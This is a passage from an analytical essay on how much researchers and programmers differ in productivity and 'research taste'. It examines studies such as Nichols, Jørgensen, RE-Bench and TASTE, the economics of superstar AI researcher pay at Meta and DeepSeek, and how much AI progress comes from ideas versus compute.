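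So one brilliant paper is poor evidence that a researcher is brilliant, much poorer than a long record. Under the model, ordinary researchers can also have an occasional great success, particularly if they publish a lot.

*Q* isn't a measure of intelligence. A physicist at a famous university who works in a fashionable field with well-known colleagues will have a high *Q* for reasons that have little to do with ability. The study also covered only people who kept publishing for decades. Many people with a low *Q* must have left physics earlier, so the spread among everyone who started is probably wider.

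### The "ten times programmer"

Much of the time spent building a more capable model goes to engineering and debugging, so differences between programmers matter as much as differences between scientists. Many people in the software industry believe that the best programmers are ten times as productive as others. Prechelt (2019) finds in *The Mythical 10x Programmer* that whether this is true depends heavily on exactly what the claim means.

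The claim goes back to an experiment that Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant published in 1968. Construx, a consultancy that defends the claim, reports in *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development* that the participants were professionals with an average of seven years' experience, and that the slowest took about 20 times as long as the fastest to write a program and over 25 times as long to debug it.

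Sackman and his colleagues tested whether programmers worked faster at a terminal connected directly to the computer, then a new idea. On each task, half of the twelve programmers used a terminal, and the other half handed in their programs and waited for the results. Some also wrote in a more convenient programming language than others. The famous ratios compare the best and worst results across all these conditions. Jørgensen reanalysed the data in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, comparing only people who had done the same task in the same environment. Within these groups, the slowest took about four times as long as the fastest.

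The ratio of worst to best is a poor measure of how much people differ, because it grows with the number of people tested. Suppose that programmers' times are lognormal and that someone one standard deviation slower than typical takes 1.65 times as long. The slowest will typically take about 5 times as long as the fastest in a group of 12, but about 21 times as long in a group of 500, even though both groups come from the same population.

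Bill Nichols of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had better data for *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020). He used records from a course in which 494 programmers each wrote the same ten small programs in C. Most were working professionals, and half had less than a year's experience. On a single program, the slowest programmer took up to 55 times as long as the fastest. Over the whole course, though, half of the programmers were within a factor of two of each other.

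Each of the 494 programmers wrote ten programs, so Nichols could also see how much each person's times varied. About half of the variation in time was between people, and the other half was between programs written by the same person. 482 programmers beat the average time at least once, and 415 were slower than average at least once. Even after ten programs, he could say with confidence only that the fastest 5% belonged somewhere in the fastest 20%.

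If half of the variation is within people, the faster of two programmers on one task will also be faster on the next only about two times in three, so a manager would learn little from seeing somebody solve one problem brilliantly. But the same figures imply that about 90% of the variation in people's averages over ten tasks reflects lasting differences between them. Nichols's title overstates his results, which show that programmers do differ in skill, though it is hard to see in a single task.

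Jørgensen combined four datasets on developers who had solved the same tasks, 21 tasks in all. Only about 30% of the variation in productivity was within the same developer, and the more productive half got 2.44 times as much done per hour as the other half. If everybody worked the same hours, the less productive half would therefore still produce about 29% of the total (1/3.44).

Nichols concludes that a few very slow programmers cause most of the spread, while Jørgensen sees a long tail of very productive ones and advises companies to look for them. Much of this disagreement may arise because Nichols measured time and Jørgensen measured output per hour. Suppose three programmers need 2, 4 and 8 hours to write the same program. Measured in hours, the slowest stands out, because he is 4 hours from the middle programmer and the fastest is only 2 hours away. But in an eight-hour day they could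 write 4, 2 and 1 such programs, and by that measure the fastest stands out.

Both studies used fairly small, clearly described tasks, which probably makes programmers look more alike than they are. Anyone who can write a short statistics program will eventually finish it, but some people would never find the cause of a fault that appears only when a thousand chips work together. Nichols limits his conclusion to routine tasks and expects the best programmers to be working on harder ones.

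Records from real companies show bigger gaps. Jørgensen describes a study of almost 200 programmers who worked on the same application over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and one person completed 8.3%, about 17 times an equal share. Some programmers worked on the application only part of the time, so this comparison exaggerates the differences in skill, perhaps by a lot.

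Much larger numbers usually refer to something other than how much work a person produces. Communications of the ACM quotes Alan Eustace, then a vice president at Google, as saying that one top-notch engineer is worth at least 300 average ones. He pointed to services such as Gmail that a single person had started. Eustace was talking about the value of the right idea, not about writing 300 times as much useful code as a colleague, which no engineer does. At a company with hundreds of millions of users, even a modest improvement is worth a great deal of money, whoever thinks of it.

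### Machine-learning experts on the same tasks

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing AI research has to Nichols's study. It is a set of seven tasks that METR designed to compare AI agents with human experts. One task was to make a training script run faster without changing its results. Another was to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run. METR supplied the computing hardware, gave 61 experts eight hours per attempt, and collected 71 attempts.

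METR scored each attempt on a scale where 0 meant no improvement on the working but mediocre starting program, and 1 meant matching a strong solution that METR had prepared. Experts scored 0 in 18% of attempts, matched or beat the strong solution in 24%, and scored in between in the other 58%.

That is a wide spread for people who had all been chosen for their expertise, and they produced nothing measurable on nearly a fifth of their working days. Most people made only one attempt, so METR's results, unlike Nichols's, can't separate lasting differences in skill from good and bad days. Some of the seven tasks were also harder than others or suited a particular expert's background. If machine learning is anything like ordinary programming, having each person do ten tasks would remove a good part of the spread.

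The experts were also given a problem with a clear score to aim for. Researchers who do about equally well on such a problem might still differ a great deal in how well they decide which experiments are worth running. Nobody of average ability took part, so the results don't show how far below the experts a trained person with an IQ of 100 would be.

Recognition in machine learning is extremely uneven. In 2025 the journal *Nature* compared several citation databases and ranked a paper on image recognition by four Microsoft researchers as the most cited of the twenty-first century. The paper introduced residual networks, which make it possible to train networks with many more layers. Its citation count ranged from about 100,000 to about 250,000, depending on the database. The paper was very important, but some of its citations reflect the field's enormous growth since it appeared, and an equally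 good idea from 1990 had far fewer later papers to cite it.

### Why measured gaps are larger than personal ones

Two equally good researchers can end up with very different records if early success makes later success easier. Suppose they start with one grant each, and each researcher's chance of winning the next grant equals their share of the grants so far. After the first new grant, one has two and the other has one, so the leader has a two-thirds chance of winning the next. After many grants, there is about a 50% chance that one researcher has more than three times as many as the other. Someone who saw only their records would probably conclude that one was much more talented.

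Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) measured it by comparing young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won a grant with others who had narrowly missed it. Reviewers had given the two groups almost identical scores, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much research funding.

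But more money doesn't always lead to better work. A 2019 study of American medical researchers by Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang found that people who narrowly missed an early grant were more likely to leave the field, but those who stayed published more highly cited papers than those who narrowly won one. Jørgensen also found no sign that better programmers pulled further ahead with experience. Everyone in his data received the same task, so a good reputation couldn't get anyone a better one.

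Team size also inflates differences in measured output. Suppose a researcher working alone writes two papers a year, and ten equally productive researchers working together write twenty. If all ten put their names on every paper, each is credited with twenty papers a year, while the lone researcher is credited with two. Dividing the credit for each paper by the number of authors removes this tenfold gap, but it gives the person who had the idea the same credit as the person who checked the references. It works especially badly for large AI models, whose technical reports can have hundreds of authors.

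Access to compute probably matters more in machine learning than in most sciences. If each idea has a 2% chance of working, a researcher with enough compute to test ten has an 18% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and one with enough to test a hundred has an 87% chance. The second researcher will look far more talented even if their ideas are no better. Their manager may then reasonably give them even more chips, widening the initial gap.

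A company could find out how much of the gap in output comes from the researchers themselves by giving them equal numbers of chips for a year, or by occasionally swapping their allocations. This would slow the company's research, because some of the people with the most chips presumably have them for good reason.

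## Research taste: choosing which experiments to run

AI researchers usually have more ideas than they have chips to test them on, so somebody has to choose which ideas to try, design the experiments and interpret the results. Researchers call skill at this "research taste", and a few forecasters have tried to estimate how much more of it the best researchers have than ordinary ones.

### What the term covers

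*TastyBench*, an attempt to test AI models for research taste, divides it into strategic and tactical taste. Suppose a model suddenly gets worse at arithmetic halfway through training. A researcher needs strategic taste to decide whether this is worth a week of work. They need tactical taste to design an experiment that shows whether the data or the learning rate caused the drop, and to interpret an ambiguous result.

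Research taste is a separate skill from coding speed. Coding faster gets results sooner, but it doesn't make a pointless experiment useful. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on how people learn from experience, distinguishes the number of experiments a person runs from how well they choose them and how much they learn from each one. Most writers on AI count both choosing experiments and learning from them as taste.

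Taste also differs from knowledge of the literature. A student who has read every paper on a subject knows a lot about what worked, but researchers publish few of their failures, so reading is a poor guide to which ideas will fail.

Research taste also differs from general cognitive ability. A brilliant physicist who is new to machine learning may follow all the mathematics and still propose an experiment that researchers in the field gave up on years ago. General ability probably helps people acquire taste, but it is unclear how much, because no study seems to have measured both in the same researchers.

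### Taste when chips are scarce

Suppose a team has enough chips for 20 medium-sized experiments a year. If 5% of the ideas it tests work, it finds one improvement. If it chooses better and 15% work, it finds three. Without better choices, it would need three times as many chips to find that many. Faster coding wouldn't help much, because the chips are already fully used.

Amdahl's law limits how much a project gains when only one of its activities speeds up. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) point out in *Takeoff Forecast* that choosing experiments better avoids this limit, because it makes each experiment more valuable without making anything faster. Their forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research.

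Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 40% for researchers at leading AI companies, whose work needs more compute. If researchers dropped nine out of ten experiments at random, they would probably slow down far more than either estimate implies. The estimates make sense only if researchers can partly tell in advance which experiments matter, or can learn much the same from smaller ones.

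Forecasters disagree about how much compute limits research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the AI 2027 team argues that smarter researchers would use compute more efficiently, and sceptics reply that finding more efficient methods takes experiments. The sceptics have a good point, since even a researcher with superb taste has to test ideas. But if they are right that chips are the main limit, choosing experiments badly slows research even more.

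Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues later built a more detailed forecasting model, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In it,

research effort = average taste × experiment throughput

where throughput depends on both chips and coding. Doubling average taste doubles research effort. With the default settings, doubling the chips available for experiments raises it by at most 57% (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57), so a company would need at least 2.9 times as many chips to match a doubling of taste. The forecasters say that only some of their settings rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

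### How much better the best researchers are

The best-known estimate comes from a survey of eight people. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company's research would go if everyone there were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. For skill at choosing experiments alone, it was 3.25 times, which is the source of *AI 2027*'s figure of about three.

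This is very weak evidence. The respondents were friends of the forecasters and may share many of their views. They were guessing about a company that has never existed, and nobody checked their guesses against any researcher's work. With eight answers, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth, so one or two different respondents could have changed it a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to differences in salary, but pay is only indirect evidence of how good someone is.

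The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses a similar figure. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies it by the same amount. The 99.9th percentile is about three standard deviations above the median, so that amount is

3.7^(1/3) ≈ 1.55

| Position among the researchers | Taste compared with the median |
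|---|---|
| 16th percentile (1 SD below) | 0.65 |
| 50th percentile | 1 |
| 84th percentile (1 SD above) | 1.55 |
| 98th percentile (2 SD above) | 2.4 |
| 99.9th percentile (3 SD above) | 3.7 |

These standard deviations describe how taste varies among researchers, so they can't be converted into IQ points.

Exceptional researchers are so rare that they barely affect the average, despite the gap of 3.7. The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the natural logarithm of the factor per standard deviation. Here σ is about 0.44, so the mean is 1.10 times the median. If we add up the taste of 1,000 researchers, the top three account for about 1% of the total and the bottom half for about a third.

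Small differences in judgment can also produce a large gap in taste, because they multiply, as in Shockley's model. If a project needs five correct decisions, someone who is right 90% of the time will succeed 3.5 times as often as someone who is right 70% of the time (0.9⁵/0.7⁵).

The forecasters also checked whether each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount, using 12 people's answers to compare the best researchers with those at the median and the 90th percentile. The effect of a standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top was 1.01 times its effect between the median and the top if the respondents had a group of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 times if they had 100 in mind. Both figures are close to 1, as expected if taste follows a lognormal distribution. But the forecasters advised taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt", and it shows at most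 that 12 people's guesses roughly fit the assumed curve.

### When a few people choose for everyone

Adding up everyone's taste makes sense only if each researcher chooses their own experiments. A reader who had discussed the model with its authors objected that the top 0.3% must matter more than their share of this sum, because they can set the direction for others.

We can see how much this matters by weighting people's taste by the share of chips they control. Suppose the three best researchers in a company of 1,000 decide how to use 30% of the chips, and the rest of the staff, with an average taste of about 1.1, decide how to use the other 70%. The weighted average is

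0.3 × 3.7 + 0.7 × 1.1 ≈ 1.9

which is over 70% higher than the simple average. The three leaders now account for nearly 60% of the total instead of 1%.

One of the forecasters replied that they had meant to replace the simple average but had run out of time. He thought a proper replacement would have to model how much compute each person controls, which would be complicated. So they largely accepted the objection, and the 1% figure is almost certainly too low for a company whose best researchers are in charge.

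But the people in charge may not have the best taste, because companies also promote people for managing staff well or joining early. If three people with median taste controlled 30% of the chips, the weighted average would be about 1.07, slightly worse than letting everyone choose for themselves.

### Whether experts agree about good research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models judge research proposals the way experienced researchers do. This first required measuring how much experienced researchers agree with each other.

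A version of Anthropic's Claude wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

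Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the discussions, agreement reached 68%, but only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, with estimated agreement of 77%. A more conventional method gave an estimate of 83%, but they could apply it to only 50 of the pairs.

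If two researchers disagree about which proposal is better, at least one of them is wrong. So if they agree on 53% of pairs, their average accuracy can't be higher than

0.53 + 0.47/2 = 76.5%

even if they are right every time they agree. On the final 92 pairs, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 88.5%. These are only upper limits, because two researchers can also agree on the worse proposal.

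The low initial agreement suggests that experienced researchers often can't tell which of two reasonable proposals is better, or at least can't agree. It doesn't show that taste is an illusion, because the same AI model wrote all the proposals, and many pairs were probably about equally good. Some disagreements also arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, and others were about whether a technique would work.

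AI models did worse. Anthropic's Fable 5 got the highest score, 60%, and the lowest was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by 10 points, so only Fable 5 did better than guessing, by a narrow margin. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models at long practical tasks. One problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the two proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

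The human figure of 77% also reflects discussion between researchers. In an online thread about *TASTE*, a co-author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. One researcher working alone might score well below 77%.

### Whether experts are right

Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so agreement with experts is the only standard. Baig and colleagues chose it because research like this has no known correct answers. But experts can all make the same mistake. Before 2012, most researchers in computer vision would have agreed on a low score for a proposal to recognise photographs with a large neural network.

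*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, shows that reviewers' ratings of a research idea can change a lot once someone carries it out. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers saw the finished projects, their ratings fell much more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and the AI's advantage disappeared.

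*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) checked predictions about AI experiments against the actual results. Experts in language processing read about two competing methods and predicted which would do better on a set of tests. They were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A language model trained for the task and connected to a search tool was right 64.4% of the time on the same kind of question.

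This result is some evidence against the view that experienced researchers generally have good taste. However, both methods in each pair came from conference papers, so the experts didn't have to spot ideas that would fail completely, which may be where taste helps most. They also couldn't run a small experiment first, as a researcher normally would.

*TastyBench* took 38 papers from early 2024 about training language models through rewards and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. It then gave AI models short descriptions of the ideas, without the results, and asked them to choose between pairs. Several models from 2025 all predicted the ranking poorly.

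Citations are a doubtful measure of whether an idea was good. A paper may gain them quickly because its authors are famous or could afford a large experiment. All the papers had also done well enough to be published and cited at least 20 times. *TastyBench* acknowledges these problems. It also didn't test any humans, so a low score doesn't show that models have worse taste than researchers.

### Whether people can learn taste

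Researchers who write about taste mostly describe it as something they learned, rather than a gift that most people could never acquire through practice. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how models work internally, compares acquiring it to training a neural network, because a researcher predicts what will happen, sees the result and adjusts. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests listing research ideas and asking a mentor to rate them, so that a beginner gets an opinion within minutes instead of waiting six months for a result.

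If this is how people learn taste, tactical taste should be much easier to acquire than taste in research directions. Someone who runs a small experiment every working day gets over a thousand results in five years, while someone who chooses a new research direction every six months gets ten, each hard to interpret because a good direction can fail through bad luck or a bug. AI agents that write the code may help people learn faster by letting them run more small experiments. But an outsider with excellent judgment about small models may have had no chance to develop similar judgment about very large ones.

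These accounts leave out people who practised just as hard and failed. Studies of mentoring avoid some of this problem. *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used records of nearly 40,000 scientists to compare students whose mentors later won prizes with students whose mentors had similar records at the time but didn't go on to win. The students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes or achieve similar success. They did best when they worked on topics of their own, so they had probably learned more than their mentor's speciality.

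The future prizewinners may still have been better at spotting promising students. Fabian Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) addresses this by studying mathematics departments in Nazi Germany, where the government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors. The dismissals had nothing to do with how good the professors' students were. Doctoral students in departments that lost distinguished mathematicians had less successful careers than students in departments that didn't.

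These two studies are good evidence that teachers matter, but neither measured taste, and a distinguished professor also helps students with contacts and references. Their subjects were already doing doctorates or training as scientists, and may have learned from good mentors partly because they were already unusually able.

### Why the estimates don't reach the average human

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. They add that the average human "basically couldn't do AI R&D at all". They give no data for either claim. The second is true of nearly everyone without training, so we can't infer from it what an average human could do after several years of practice with a good mentor.

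Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates don't even cover the lower half of a company's own researchers. The questions about the best and median researchers, and the check that used the 90th percentile, all concern the upper half of a highly selected group. Kokotajlo and Lifland found it confusing to compare the worst researcher at a company with the median, because hiring removes most people below some level and distorts the bottom of the distribution.

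There is no evidence for how far below the median researcher a trained person with an IQ of 100 would be in taste. If they were five standard deviations below, the formula would give them about a ninth of that researcher's taste (1.55⁻⁵). If they were ten below, it would give them about an eightieth. The formula also assumes that choosing experiments has no ability floor, because it gives everybody some taste, however far down the scale they are.

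## What very high pay for a few researchers shows

Some AI researchers earn many times as much as their colleagues, although Meta, the owner of Facebook, disputes some of the most famous figures. But a company can have good reason to pay one researcher thirty times as much as another who is nearly as good. *AI 2027* cites differences in salary as a sign that the best AI researchers are far better than ordinary ones. The argument is that companies pay people for what they add, so the highest earners must be many times better than their colleagues. If so, an average human would contribute very little by comparison.

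### The reported figures

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of annual pay. A postdoc, who has a temporary university job after a doctorate, earns around $50,000. Most researchers at leading AI companies earn roughly $1 million, and a few "superstars" earn over $30 million. By these estimates, a superstar earns about 30 times as much as a typical colleague and 600 times as much as a postdoc. The superstar estimate depends on the accuracy of news reports.

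Many of those reports concern Meta, which recruited heavily for a new AI laboratory in the summer of 2025. According to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025), the New York Times reported that 24-year-old researcher Matt Deitke's deal was worth $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led a team at Apple, would get tens of millions of dollars a year.

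Other figures are less reliable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) repeats a WIRED report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, but *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that a Meta spokesman called such claims false. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch was offered as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, which Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous". Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who had supposedly received $100 million each for leaving OpenAI, called the claim "fake news". The packages tend to consist largely of stock options, which could lose most of their value if Meta's share price fell.

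### Whether pay measures ability

Meta's first offer to Deitke was about $125 million over four years, according to The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). The reported final deal was twice that, and a change in his research ability can't explain the increase.

Top pay has also risen much faster than researchers' ability could have. In 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, top pay was about $500,000, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. If pay measured ability, today's best-paid researchers would be sixty times as able as those of 2017.

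Pay also varies by country. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that packages for elite AI specialists in China reach 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, a year. Deitke's reported deal averages 22 times as much. He is very unlikely to be 22 times as good as the best-paid specialists in China, whose companies also build strong models. Pay depends on working conditions too. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites evidence that companies can attract researchers for roughly 20% less if they let them publish their work.

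Even an employer that judged everybody's work perfectly wouldn't pay people the full value of that work. It only has to pay enough to keep them, and that depends on how easily it could replace them. A company might be unable to build a good model without labellers, yet pay each of them little because many other people could do the job. So low pay is also poor evidence that a person's work contributes nothing.

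### The superstar effect

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can produce enormous differences in pay. This "superstar effect" requires that one person's work can reach a very large market and that employers or customers cannot make up for lower quality by buying a greater quantity.

Sprinting meets both conditions, because billions of people could watch the same race and two slightly slower runners can't combine their speeds. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, a margin of just over 1%, but hardly anyone remembers who came second. A plumber's work can't reach many people at once, because a plumber can fix only one sink at a time. American pay data roughly fit this explanation. An actor at the 90th percentile of earnings for the profession makes 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is only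 1.4.

AI research seems to meet the first condition easily, since a handful of models serve the almost one billion people who use ChatGPT. Epoch AI argues that it meets the second because companies are short of compute. Suppose a company can run only ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of them, and a merely very good researcher from two. Hiring any number of very good researchers wouldn't produce the third insight, because they would all learn from the same two experiments.

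To see what the third insight is worth, assume that each insight makes a chatbot worth five cents more per user per year, that the company can collect all of that money, and that it has a billion users. Each insight then brings in

$0.05 × 1,000,000,000 = $50 million a year

The superstar's three insights bring in $150 million and the very good researcher's two bring in $100 million. The very good researcher can't demand $100 million, because the company could hire somebody equally good for, say, $1 million. But nobody else can supply the third insight, so the company could pay the superstar up to $51 million before it would do better with the very good researcher. The superstar might then earn 51 times as much for producing 1.5 times as many insights. With only a million users, the third insight would be worth $50,000 a year and the two salaries would be almost the same.

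The superstar also has to be rare. If a hundred people could supply all three insights, they would compete for the job, and their pay would fall. The company must face at least one rival bidder too, or it could keep most of the $50 million.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that all very good researchers miss the same insight. Suppose instead that each misses one of the three at random. Two of them together would then find all three insights two-thirds of the time, and three would do so eight times out of nine. The company could then get nearly everything the superstar offers for $3 million. Epoch AI uses the example as an illustration and has no data on which assumption is closer to the truth. Experienced researchers often disagree about which of two proposals is better, which suggests that they don't all have the same blind spots. But somebody still has to recognise who is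 right, and that also takes research taste.

### Other reasons to pay so much

Competition between companies can raise pay even further. Some people in the industry think whoever first automates a large share of human work will gain trillions of dollars. If a company expects to gain $1 trillion from being first, a researcher who raises its chances by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $100 million to it. The researcher may be worth much less to society, because most of that gain comes at the expense of whichever company would otherwise have been first.

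Spending on chips has a similar effect. A company that spends $20 billion a year on compute gains the equivalent of $100 million a year from someone who makes that compute half a percent more useful. A researcher with the same skill now directs far more expensive equipment than in 2017, which is probably one of the main reasons pay has risen so much since then.

Researchers who change employers also know things that their new colleagues don't. Someone who has seen a rival's unpublished results may know that a promising method fails in large models, which their new employer might otherwise spend millions of dollars finding out. This knowledge is valuable whether or not the researcher is brilliant, and it loses value as methods change.

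Many of the highest earners are managers as well as researchers. Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta hired from OpenAI, sets the research agenda for its new laboratory. A manager who makes a hundred people 5% more productive adds as much as five extra people, without being five times as good at research as any of them. Famous researchers also attract other researchers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a former head of North American recruitment at Google DeepMind, who compares them to star quarterbacks. She also warns against collecting researchers like trophies, because even a very talented team needs to work well together.

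Companies may also misjudge how much a researcher is worth. Suppose five companies bid for someone who would add $30 million a year, and they estimate that figure at $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 million. Their average estimate is right, but the most optimistic company wins, and it has to pay just over $40 million a year to outbid the next one. It therefore loses more than $10 million a year, an example of what economists call the winner's curse.

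Sanders and Schneier think the whole strategy is misguided, because teams and institutions do the most important scientific work. They cite a study of papers published between 1900 and 2011, which found that larger teams had more impact even after accounting for self-citation. This is a good reason to doubt that one person could replace a research group, but weaker evidence that individuals differ little, since the best researchers may attract the most collaborators and money.

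### What Meta's new laboratory produced

If exceptional researchers make as much difference as their pay suggests, hiring dozens of them should have visible results. In August 2025 Meta offered the public no competitive reasoning model, a model that works through a problem before answering. In April 2026, about ten months after the company's new laboratory was formed, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the laboratory's first model, a reasoning model. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion weights that anyone can download. Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site, describes it as the most capable downloadable model from the United States. Meta also released the models it considers its most capable that month. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims state-of-the-art performance for them on tasks that AI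 agents carry out, but that is the company's own assessment.

Muse Ember, the laboratory's smallest model, is easier to compare with its rivals. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports the following scores from November 2026.

| Test | Muse Ember | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests | 36 | 36 | 28 |
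| Business workflows | 37.8 | 13.9 | 20.2 |
| Real engineering tasks | 27.2 | 34.9 | 25.2 |

Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) also claims that Ember matches Haiku's best overall score at about a third of the cost. Meta had therefore become competitive in small, cheap models, though these scores are little evidence of how its largest models compare with other companies'.

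The hiring probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because Meta was also spending enormous sums on data centres and had reorganised its AI work under new leaders. Nobody knows what its existing staff would have built with the same chips and freedom. We also can't conclude much from Meta's failure to leave its rivals far behind, because they employ highly paid researchers too.

### Who works at DeepSeek

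People who think that AI companies overpay for stars often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek reported that its R1 model, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. The core team behind R1 had only about 150 people, according to *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In a popular version of the story, young, inexperienced researchers beat the experts.

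Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the publication records of 211 of the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Their median citation count was 249, compared with 338 for the researchers credited on OpenAI's o1 report. The median was 501 for the 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers, so the people at the centre of the work were established researchers. OpenAI had more researchers with exceptionally high citation counts, and its average was 4,403 citations per author, compared with 1,059 for DeepSeek.

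An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose careers the researchers could trace, 53.5% had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. The median number of citations had risen to 681, partly because many people had cited DeepSeek's own papers from 2025. Some of those citations therefore reflect the company's success rather than the talent that led to it.

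The database behind both studies may also mix up records of people who share a name. It links DeepSeek's authors to a children's hospital, a cancer centre and several drug companies, which are unlikely places to find so many people who build language models. Such mistakes would probably make the staff look more experienced and international than they are.

Not all the authors were researchers, either. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists 197 people, including 30 who worked on data annotation and 17 in business and compliance. The median experience for all authors is therefore a poor guide to the researchers' experience.

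DeepSeek's staff are still a highly selected group. *DeepSeek无人创业* (roughly, "Nobody leaves DeepSeek to start a company"; Feng, 2026) describes a research team full of graduates from top universities. One of them, Pan Zizheng, turned down the chip maker Nvidia to join in 2023, according to The Business Times' *归国者* ("The returnees"). DeepSeek's success suggests that a company can build a strong model without paying anyone $60 million a year, but it isn't evidence about people of average ability.

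DeepSeek's case doesn't isolate the effect of talent either. The company put the cost of V3's final training run at about $6 million, but Zegart and Johnston report that experts put the true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars. DeepSeek is also organised in an unusual way. According to Feng, there are essentially no managers between the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his researchers, and the company can redirect resources to a young employee's good idea. Liang discourages overtime because he thinks tired people make bad decisions that waste compute. And R1 came out after o1, so its developers already knew that a model of this kind could work.

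Liang evidently doesn't think his researchers are easy to replace. He told investors that he would not compromise on keeping the team stable, and DeepSeek has given important staff stock options. Between November 2025 and April 2026, at least four of the 31 people who had worked on all of the first five papers joined other companies. DeepSeek still released its V4 model that April, but the four had probably done much of their work on it before they left, so its later models will be a better test of how much it needed them.

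## How much AI progress depends on exceptional ideas

Companies that pay researchers very well usually also have a lot of chips, so we can't tell from their success whether ideas or compute made the difference. If better models come mostly from a few brilliant ideas, a person of average ability can add little that matters. If they come mostly from more compute and many small improvements, there is much more useful work for people who never have a brilliant idea, though it may still be too hard for most of them.

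### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for the importance of compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs because this helped in the short run, but as computation got cheaper, simpler programs that could use more of it did better. In chess, for example, many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching through an enormous number of positions. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

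The lesson is especially bitter for able researchers, because methods that used more compute outperformed many clever ideas. But more compute helps only if a program can use it, and somebody had to find the methods that could. Sutton also picked his examples knowing how they had turned out, and he didn't try to measure how much of the progress came from compute.

### How researchers divide the credit

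To compare methods with compute, researchers work out how much compute a method saves. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, its efficiency gain is 3, and a developer who uses it with 1,000 chips does as well as a rival with 3,000 chips and the old method. Researchers call this combined quantity effective compute:

effective compute = compute × efficiency gain

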